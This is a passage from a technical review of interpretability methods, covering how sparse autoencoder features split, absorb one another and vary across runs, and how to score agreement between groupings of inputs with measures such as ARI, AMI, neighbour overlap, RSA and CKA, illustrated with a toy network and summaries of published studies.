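With a fourth entry, the small network's dictionary could give each input its own direction, using only 4 active entries. Feature 1, which covered A and C, would split in two, and every group would have a single member.

Leask and colleagues give a more realistic example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square switches on two features. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square switches on only one. The penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it has no separate features for "blue" and "square".

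"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, so they carried information it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Other features duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and helped only when they replaced the similar features there.

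Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, to see whether those features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Overall, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts.

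In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that such a list may exist after all. They prove that if activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the data combine those directions freely enough, no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active features per input. Our four-entry dictionary can use fewer only because C always mixes features 1 and 3 in the same proportion. If the proportions varied, a single direction could not represent C exactly.

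Their theory also predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. In one case, a general feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could activate as many features at once as the largest, so too tight a limit on active features may have caused the splitting.

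The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of a small dictionary can therefore survive while most of a large one remains unexplained. Embedding models may also behave differently from the layers of a language model that predicts one token at a time.

A stronger penalty can stop the splitting, at least in a toy case. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task that limits the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features kept rising with a penalty of 0.01 but levelled off with a penalty of 0.1 or more. With a penalty of 10, the features disappeared.

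### Absorption

Splitting is a minor problem if the pieces are recognisable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one such case in the language model Gemma 2 2B, which had separate features for tokens beginning with "L" and "l". Their paper, *A is for Absorption* (2024), is mainly about a less visible problem. For example, one of the model's features seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most of these tokens but not on "short".

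A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found that this specific feature had absorbed this case of the general one. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. Once they had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the feature made almost no difference.

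The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the general and the specific concept have directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Representing them with two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the vector just as well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. One feature can stand for both because the specific concept never occurs without the general one. In a toy dataset with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, its feature absorbed the general concept.

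*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the specific cases". This turns a hierarchy into separate categories, which a sparse code represents more efficiently. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

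Absorption changes the groups. If we add the entry (4, 1, 2) to the small network's first dictionary, C needs one active feature instead of two. Feature 1 then fires only on A, even though C contains twice as much of feature 1's direction as A does. A researcher looking at feature 1's group would conclude that A and C have nothing in common. In a real model, someone using a feature to find all deceptive text could miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features.

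### What an SAE finds in an untrained network

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so it is a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the feature's score measured how well that description predicted where it fired. In many settings, the random networks' scores were similar to the trained networks' scores.

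Features in the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few, in every layer, while those in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. An untrained network still receives different vectors for different words, and an SAE can find those. A good description therefore shows that a feature fires consistently on something, but not that the network learned it.

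Other tests distinguish trained from untrained models better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B and found only slightly higher description scores for the trained model, but clearly better results when a few features had to identify a labelled concept. Some of this gap exists without an SAE, since simple classifiers on the raw activations scored 94% for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of stable features fell sharply on an untrained GPT-2, so checking a second seed catches a failure that reading the descriptions would miss.

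Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed its encoder or decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying labelled concepts. The mildest restriction still allows substantial learning, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can have a learned component of 0.6. Even so, the small gaps suggest that high scores on the standard measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

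Their test on artificial data supports this. Each vector combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of this assumes that a concept has a single direction. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, don't fit this assumption. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied such curved arrangements, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for colours, temperatures and years (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Moving an activation vector along a manifold, for instance from the centre of the "Wednesday" vectors to the centre of the "Thursday" vectors, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

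An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a small, fixed set of features whose strengths vary along it. It could also cover the manifold with local features, each firing on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues tried five SAE designs and found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features together represent the manifold. When the manifold represented calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. Reconstructing a manifold well took far more features than it has dimensions.

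This can mislead anyone who groups inputs by shared features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each day of the week. Any two different days then have a Jaccard index of 0, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Cosines between the original activation vectors would show the difference. The order of the days remains in the features' directions but not in which features are active. SAEs trained with different seeds can also divide the same curve at different points, which may explain part of the instability. To recover the whole concept, a researcher has to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that which features fire together was a better guide to this than the features' directions.

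### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replaced the dictionary with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that divides activation space into overlapping regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a few directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ, along which its members vary:

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here z lists the input's position along those directions. The model assigns an input to regions by Bayes' rule:

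share of region k = πₖpₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(x)

Here, πₖ is how common the region is, and pₖ(x) is the density at x of a bell-shaped distribution with that region's centre and spread. Assigning each input to the region with the largest share gives separate groups. Four inputs are too few to fit the model properly, but its training starts from k-means clustering, which would put A with C and B with D.

Shafran and colleagues fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten directions per region. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, and others a single word in different contexts. They then tested how well each method could isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, such as the continent a city is in, so that changing this part changes the model's answer. The scores are percentages:

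| Information | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, MFA | Llama, SAE | Llama, MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The regions did better than the SAE features every time. On the multiple-choice task, however, the best method that learns from labelled examples scored about 92% on both models, and on Llama even principal component analysis, which takes the directions of greatest variance, did better than MFA, at 74.3%. Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models' writing towards a topic better than SAE features did in most settings, though not as well as prompting the model. Its median score was roughly twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except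 at one Llama layer.

They also report that, weighted by size, 96% of an MFA decomposition was interpretable, against 29% for SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. For SAEs, a language model judged whether a feature's existing description fitted the context, so a poor description would count against a sound feature. For positions within an MFA region, people judged whether an input's nearest neighbours shared a theme that distant members lacked.

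Researchers still have to choose how many regions to use. Regions became narrower as their number increased, especially in Gemma. A concept can also extend over several regions. In the models with about 8,000 regions, 61% of those examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. If each input is assigned to one region, it again gets only one label.

### Useful without being unique

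Researchers disagree about how much the lack of a unique dictionary matters. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and develop methods that improve it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) responds to a different criticism, that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept. In those tests, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody does, for example when searching a medical model for correlations it shouldn't rely on.

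This defence seems right for discovery. If a feature leads someone to a spurious correlation, they can check the correlation in the data, and it is just as real even if an SAE trained with another seed would not have revealed it. Paulo and Belrose similarly call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

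Researchers can also keep the features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, though the method requires training several SAEs first.

The defence is much weaker for claims about what a model lacks. A missing feature may turn up with another seed or a larger dictionary, or more specific features may have absorbed it. The defence is also much weaker for counts of a model's concepts, which depend on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty.

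## Measuring how far two groupings agree

We have now grouped the small network's four inputs in three different ways. Sign patterns give {A, B} and {C, D}, directions give {A, C} and {B, D}, and activation times gradient gives {A, B, D} and {C}. These differences are easy to see with four inputs, but with 10,000 inputs in 50 groups we need a score, and we need to know what counts as a high or low score.

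### The procedure

1. Fix the inputs, the token position, the layer and the number of groups.
2. Compute both groupings, using the same clustering algorithm if possible.
3. Score their agreement.
4. Find out what score two unrelated groupings would get.
5. Find out what score each measure gets against itself when it is run again with another random seed or another sample of inputs.

Step 1 matters because changing any of these settings can regroup the inputs even when the measure stays the same. For example, leaving neuron 3 out of the sign patterns put all four inputs in one group. Step 2 avoids the problem with Marks and colleagues' clusters, which differed in more than their similarity measure.

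### Counting pairs

Cluster 3 in one grouping need not correspond to cluster 3 in the other. The Rand index gets around this by looking at pairs of inputs. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put it together or both keep it apart:

Rand index = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

The four inputs form six pairs. The sign-pattern and direction groupings don't place any of the same pairs together, but both separate A from D and B from C. They agree on two of the six pairs, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. The sign-pattern and attribution groupings both place A with B and separate C from A and from B. They agree on three pairs, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. The index for the direction and attribution groupings is also 0.5.

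A score of 0.5 looks like partial agreement, but here it is exactly what chance would give. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, set out the correction. If one grouping puts a share p of all pairs together and the other a share q, then

expected Rand index = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) rescales the score so that this expected value becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

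ARI = (Rand index − expected) / (1 − expected)

| Groupings compared | Rand index | Expected by chance | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign patterns, directions | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.5 |
| Sign patterns, attribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Directions, attribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A negative ARI means less agreement than chance would give. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so two unrelated splits of this kind match a third of the time, with an ARI of 1, and otherwise score −0.5. A score of −0.5 is therefore not evidence that sign patterns and directions are opposed. The zeros are even less informative, because a two-and-two split always agrees with a three-and-one split on exactly three of the six pairs of inputs, whichever input is alone, and so always scores 0.

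With more inputs, unrelated groupings consistently score close to 0 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), so the ARI becomes informative. The uncorrected Rand index gives unrelated groupings higher scores as the number of groups grows. With 50 equal groups in each grouping, the expected score is about 0.96, because both groupings put nearly every pair of inputs in different groups.

### Mutual information

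We can also ask how much one grouping tells us about the other. Suppose there are N inputs, group i of one grouping has aᵢ members, group j of the other has bⱼ, and the two groups share nᵢⱼ. Then

mutual information = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) ln(N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ))

The adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this for chance in the same way:

AMI = (mutual information − expected) / (upper limit − expected)

The upper limit is often the average of the two groupings' entropies, where a grouping's entropy is −Σ (aᵢ/N) ln(aᵢ/N). For sign patterns and directions, the mutual information is 0 and the AMI is −0.5. For sign patterns and attribution, the mutual information is 0.22, about a third of the average entropy, but the AMI is 0 because every arrangement of groups with these sizes gives the same mutual information.

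*FastAMI* (2023) explains that uncorrected mutual information tends to rise with the number of groups and is largest when every input has its own group. This matters for sign patterns because most inputs to a large network have a unique one. Without the correction, unique patterns would seem to carry complete information about any other grouping, even though their AMI with that grouping is 0.

Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) showed in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that the ARI and the AMI belong to one family of scores. They recommend the ARI when the reference grouping has large groups of equal size, and the AMI when it is unbalanced and some groups are small. A group of 1,000 inputs contains 499,500 pairs and a group of ten contains 45, so large groups dominate scores that count pairs, such as the ARI. Concepts probably differ a lot in how many inputs they cover,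 which favours the AMI, but reporting both takes little extra work.

### Which kind of chance

Both corrections normally assume that a random grouping keeps the same group sizes and shuffles the inputs among the groups. Gates and Ahn point out that this doesn't fit k-means, which fixes the number of groups but not their sizes. They also derive corrections for random groupings that keep only the number of groups, and for random groupings chosen from all possible ones. The ARI between the sign-pattern and attribution groupings is 0 under the usual assumption, −0.02 with only the number of groups fixed, and −0.125 with nothing fixed. Between the sign-pattern and direction groupings, it is −0.5, −0.36 and −0.5, respectively.

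They found that this choice can change which two groupings score as most similar, and *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) describes this dependence as a drawback of adjusted scores. For comparing measures of similarity, shuffling with fixed group sizes seems a sensible default, because it tests whether the two measures put the same inputs together, regardless of whether their groups are similar in size.

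### The noise ceiling

Suppose that sign patterns and directions have an ARI of 0.3 in some layer of a real model. To interpret that score, we need to cluster the directions again with another seed and compare the two runs. If the two runs have an ARI of 0.35 with each other, the two measures agree almost as well as repeated runs of the same measure. If the runs have an ARI of 0.95, the two measures group the inputs differently.

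This limit is called the noise ceiling, a term from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the score that the true model would be expected to reach, given the noise in the data. The paper estimates it from brain recordings of several people. Comparing each person with the average of everyone gives an upper bound, because the average contains that person's own noise. Comparing each person with the average of the others gives a lower bound. If the best model reaches a low ceiling, researchers need to improve the experiment before they can find fault with the model.

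A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it processes an input, so the noise comes from the analysis. There are at least three sources to vary:

- **The clustering seed.** Algorithms such as k-means start from random positions and can settle on different groups.
- **The sample of inputs.** We can cluster two random subsets that overlap and score the agreement on the inputs they share.
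- **The SAE seed.** If a measure uses dictionary features, we can train a second SAE and group the inputs again.

Varying only the clustering seed can make a measure look more reliable than it is. A deterministic algorithm returns the same groups for every seed, even if removing a tenth of the inputs would rearrange them. A safer test varies everything the final claim is meant to generalize across.

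The two measures may differ in reliability. For correlations with independent noise, the highest expected score is the geometric mean of the two self-agreements, so self-agreements of 0.9 and 0.4 give a ceiling of 0.6. This is only a rule of thumb for the ARI and AMI.

With SAEs, the ceiling also depends on what we compare. Besides the one-to-one matching that Paulo and Belrose used, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine between each feature and its best match, and the share of features whose best match is above 0.7. These two scores are more lenient because several features can have the same best match. An ARI between groupings of inputs doesn't require matching features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same part of activation space, so the ARI could be high even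 when few features recur.

### Comparing neighbours

Clustering turns many degrees of similarity into a few yes-or-no decisions, and it can lose agreement on the way. A simple alternative is to find the k nearest neighbours of each input under both measures and count how many they have in common:

neighbour overlap = average number of shared neighbours / k

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that uses the Jaccard index of the two sets of neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated measures have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

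In the small network with k = 1, sign patterns and attribution agree on the nearest neighbour of A, B and C but not of D. The overlap is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.33 expected by chance, even though the ARI is 0. Under attribution, D is C's nearest neighbour but is slightly closer to A and B than to C. Clustering therefore puts C by itself, so the ARI does not reflect the link between C and D.

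A suitable k depends on the size of the dataset. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that with more inputs and the same k, each input's neighbours are closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Overlap can then fall even though the networks haven't changed. In their tests on pairs of models, overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

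### Comparing whole similarity matrices

We can also use every pair of inputs, as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does. RSA works as well for two measures on one network as for two networks. The similarities it correlates can come from any function, including the Hamming distance between sign patterns or the Jaccard index of active features.

| Measures compared | ARI | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Correlation of similarities |
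|---|---|---|---|
| Sign patterns, directions | −0.5 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Sign patterns, attribution | 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Directions, attribution | 0 | 0 or 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Average by chance | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

(A and B are equally close to D under attribution, so one entry depends on how we break the tie.)

The correlations in the table are Pearson correlations, which assume a roughly linear relationship between the two sets of similarities. Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations, which need only the order to match. When one measure produces many ties, as sign patterns over a few neurons do, they recommend Kendall's τ_A, because Spearman's correlation tends to favour such measures. τ_A is the number of comparisons ordered the same way minus the number ordered oppositely, with the difference divided by the total number of comparisons. With τ_A, the Pearson correlation of −0.32 becomes 0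 and the one of 0.49 becomes 0.27.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products. Let K and L be the tables for the two measures, after centring both sets of vectors. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, but it isn't 0 for unrelated data. CKA between the sign patterns and the attribution vectors is 0.62, while the average over all ways of shuffling the inputs is 0.42. Gröger and colleagues show that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For n inputs and unrelated Gaussian vectors with d dimensions and equal variance in every direction, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), so 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs give about 0.8. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but it can still be large. Klabunde and colleagues mention a debiased version, which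 matters most when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

A more general remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one measure, recompute the score, and repeat. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles and took the value that only 5% of chance scores should exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (maximum − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best score has to run the same search on the shuffled data, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. The same applies to trying several values of k or several numbers of groups. However, Shi, Han and colleagues found that calibrating the best score over all layers could reverse a trend that survived when they calibrated the score from a layer fixed in advance. Choosing the layer beforehand avoids this problem.

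Which score to use depends on the claim. The ARI and AMI suit a claim that a model treats certain inputs as one group. Neighbour overlap is better when the similarities don't form clean groups, as happened after centring in the small network, or when only close resemblance matters. It also stays the same if one measure stretches all distances while keeping their order, a change that can lower CKA. RSA and CKA suit claims about the whole arrangement of inputs, including how far apart unlike inputs are. CKA is convenient when a measure is already an inner product, like the neural path kernel or a comparison of weight gradients. RSA and CKA are both sensitive to superposition when they compare different networks.

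### Scoring groups that overlap

The ARI and AMI assume that each input belongs to one group, which is rarely true of dictionary features. The omega index extends the ARI to overlapping groups by counting agreement on a pair of inputs only if the pair shares the same number of groups in both groupings. The first dictionary for the small network gives the groups {A, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. These agree with the grouping by direction on five of six pairs, with three expected by chance, so the omega index is 0.67. They agree with the grouping by sign pattern on three of six pairs, so the index is 0. Although the dictionary contains the sign-pattern group {C, D}, its overall agreement with the sign patterns is no better than chance. Features that are on for every input should be left out before the index is computed, since they add one to the number of groups every pair shares.

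We can check whether a feature matches a group by comparing the inputs the feature fires on with the inputs in the group. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) list five scores for this in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which they used to find features that fire together. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, all of them inside a group of 10,000.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
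| Jaccard index | in both / in at least one | 0.01 |
| Dice score | 2 × in both / sum of the two sizes | 0.02 |
| Overlap coefficient | in both / size of the smaller set | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | (in both + in neither) / all inputs | 0.90 |
| Phi coefficient | correlation of the two on/off lists | 0.09 |

Simple matching is high mainly because both sets are small. The overlap coefficient is 1 because the feature lies inside the group, but a feature that fired on a single member would also score 1. The Jaccard index and the phi coefficient are better for testing whether the two sets are the same. If we search thousands of features for the best match, we again need to run the same search on shuffled data.

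### Scores that mislead

**Different numbers of groups.** Suppose one measure gives two equal groups and the other divides each of them into five. The groupings are consistent with each other, but with many inputs their ARI is only 0.2. Their AMI is about 0.46 if the upper limit is the average entropy, and 1 if it is the smaller entropy. Gates and Ahn list both limits among the common choices, so the limit needs to be reported with the AMI. Scoring the groupings at several matched numbers of groups would show whether one is a finer version of the other.

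**One giant cluster.** If two unrelated groupings each put 95% of inputs in one group and the rest in another, their expected Rand index is 0.83. The ARI corrects this. But if a measure puts every input in a single group, its ARI and AMI with any grouping that has more than one group are 0, because it failed to find groups rather than because it found different ones. HDBSCAN, which Black and colleagues used, leaves some inputs unassigned, and treating these as one group can accidentally create a giant cluster. It is better to score only the inputs that both runs assigned and to report how many there were.

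Two groupings can agree only because both separate the inputs by topic or token. Suppose half the inputs are computer code and half are English. Both measures separate the two topics, but they divide each topic into two equal groups in unrelated ways. The ARI is 0.33 and the AMI is 0.5 overall, but both are about 0 within either topic. Tokens can have the same effect, since every occurrence of "the" may look alike under any measure, even in an untrained network. Topic can strongly affect how features group, too. When Li and colleagues divided the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B into two clusters by how often they fired together, one cluster was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English documents.

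A researcher can check for this by scoring each topic or token separately, or by shuffling inputs only within a topic or token. The restricted shuffle makes the chance score include any agreement that the topic or token alone produces. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles anyway, because an ordinary shuffle assumes that all inputs are interchangeable.

**A highly significant agreement can still be weak.** Li and colleagues also clustered about 16,000 features by the cosines between their directions and compared the result with the clusters of features that fire together. The AMI was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled labels, which rules out chance. But if each clustering had two equal groups of 8,000, the standard deviation under shuffling would be only about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would be an AMI of about 0.06. With more groups,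 the same number of standard deviations would mean a higher AMI. The strength of the agreement should be judged by comparing the AMI itself with the noise ceiling. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, several models had very small but significant correlations with the reference data.

An ordinary significance test on RSA scores is also wrong, because the pairs aren't independent. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, and one unusual input affects 999 of them. The test therefore has to shuffle whole inputs, not individual pairs, and resampling to find a margin of error has to draw whole inputs too. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) draws inputs at random with replacement and leaves out any pair that matches an input with its own copy.

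They also found that simply resampling two factors at once makes the margin of error too wide, because it counts the variance from measurement noise three times. The two factors are inputs and people for brain data, and could be inputs and training seeds for networks. Their correction adds the variances from resampling each factor alone, doubles the sum and subtracts the variance from resampling both together.

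## What published comparisons have found

Four studies come close to showing how far the measures agree in real networks. In each, either something besides the similarity measure changed or the grouped items were not inputs, so we should interpret the numbers with some care.

### Features that fire together

Among the published comparisons, the one by Li and colleagues kept the most conditions constant. They used spectral clustering to group the same set of about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B twice, once by direction and once by co-firing. They counted co-firing in 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text.

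Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing if its strength was above 1. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document, split them into blocks of 256, and counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block. About 41 features are active on an average token, so a great many can fire in one block, and two can count as firing together without ever being active on the same token. Co-firing in this sense probably reflects shared topics more than anything else.

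Five scores, including the Jaccard index and the phi coefficient, each converted the counts into similarities. Clusters from the phi coefficient matched the cosine clusters best, though all five scores produced a cluster for code and mathematics. With three clusters instead of two, the phi coefficient mainly split the English features into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

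Li and colleagues plot the AMI but don't print its values. The scale of their chart goes up to about 0.2 for 10 to 1,000 clusters. For the test that gave 954 standard deviations, it goes up to about 0.06, which matches the earlier estimate for two equal groups. When two clusterings each split the features into equal halves, an AMI of 0.06 means that about 64% of the features fall in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance.

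Another of their tests suggests that the directions hold more information about co-firing than clustering them by cosine shows. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction, then tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random directions, on a chart whose accuracy axis runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Training can fit a classifier to whichever division of the directions best matches the co-firing clusters, while clustering by cosine picks out the most prominent division. Two measures can therefore share a good deal of information and still produce rather different groups.

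Li and colleagues did not estimate a noise ceiling, which is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. They could have done so by counting co-firing on a second set of documents or by training a second SAE. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.06 and 1 comes from disagreement between the measures and how much comes from unstable clustering.

The bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues grouped features, not inputs. In a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, they clustered the columns, while a claim that a model treats certain inputs alike concerns the rows. In the small network's first dictionary, features 1 and 2 have a cosine of 8/17, or 0.47, and feature 3 has a cosine of 0 with both. But feature 1 fires on A and C, and feature 2 fires on B and D, so they never fire on the same input and their phi coefficient is −1. Feature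 3 has a phi coefficient of 0 with each of them. Features 1 and 2 are therefore the most similar pair by cosine and the least similar by phi, but we can't infer from either result whether A belongs with B or with C.

### Gradients and hidden states

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 training data attribution methods in four families. These methods try to identify which training documents contributed most to a model's output. Many do this by looking for training documents that resemble the test document, so they contain a measure of similarity. Schoenegger and Roth compared inputs, and they took two of their measures from the same model.

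| Family | Methods | What stands for a document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4 | the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, either raw or rescaled in one of three ways |
| The model's own states | 3 | the last token's final-layer vector, the average final-layer vector, or a summary of the attention patterns |
| Outside embeddings | 2 | a vector from a separate model built to represent texts |
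| Shared words | 3 | a list of word-overlap scores with the training documents |

One study fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, producing 35 models. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and tracing facts. The study compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each model.

CKA was high between methods in the gradient family and between the two embedding models. It was low across families, including between gradients scaled to length 1 and the model's average final-layer vectors. That pair is close to a direct comparison of weight gradients with directions. Rank correlations between gradient methods and embedding models were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth cite a 2021 study of BERT models by Pezeshkpour and colleagues that found modest correlations for such pairs.

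In the small network, directions and weight gradients gave the same groups, and the two sets of cosines correlate at 0.98, so their disagreement in the language model is unexpected. Weight gradients also depend on the backward signals, which are very similar for every input in the small network, which has only one output. In a language model, the backward signals depend on which words come next in each document, so they can vary much more. This may be why the agreement disappears, although Schoenegger and Roth did not test this explanation.

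Schoenegger and Roth also asked whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. They fitted a separate classifier for each test document. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods from the same family. Across families, it passed 0.65 only for word overlap paired with embeddings. Some pairs of gradient methods had high accuracy but a low rank correlation. They conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

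This explanation doesn't seem right, because a full ranking is nothing more than the order of all its pairs. If two methods order a share p of pairs the same way, and there are no ties, Kendall's τ is 2p − 1. But the classifier has a single weight, which can be negative, so a method that orders every pair backwards counts as a perfect predictor. For random pairs, then,

accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|) / 2

An accuracy of 0.75 implies an average |τ| of 0.5. If the average τ is near zero, the most natural explanation is that two methods rank documents in much the same order for some test documents and in nearly the reverse order for others. An accuracy of 0.65 implies an average |τ| of 0.3, so gradients and hidden states agree weakly at best, even if we ignore the sign.

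The gradient methods agree closely partly because all four start from the same gradient and then rescale it, so their agreement can't serve as a noise ceiling. Training the same model twice and comparing the two sets of gradients would give a better ceiling. Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree according to their CKA scores, and the overall pattern was stable, with an average correlation of 0.80 between trees for different models and datasets. But the trees from CKA and the trees from rank correlations had a correlation of only 0.05, so which methods look alike depends heavily on how we score their agreement.

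Other things changed along with the measure. The hidden states came from the final layer, while the gradients covered the small set of weights that were added and trained during fine-tuning. Most of the methods also used inner products rather than cosines, so long vectors could rank highly regardless of direction.

Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 examples, comparing a document's five nearest neighbours under two methods at a time. In one mathematics example, the test document and its gradient neighbours all broke problems into smaller ones, while the hidden-state neighbours did not. Gradients, final-layer vectors and embeddings also tended to put refusals of unsafe requests near statements about when a model's knowledge ends. The topics are unrelated, but both are presumably cases of a model declining to answer. Word overlap often matched documents only because they shared a prompt template.

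### Meaning and attribution

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* compares attribution with meaning. It samples 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B, each at most 20 tokens long, to each of 300 ambiguous questions. It represents every answer with an attribution vector and with a meaning vector from a separate model, EmbeddingGemma.

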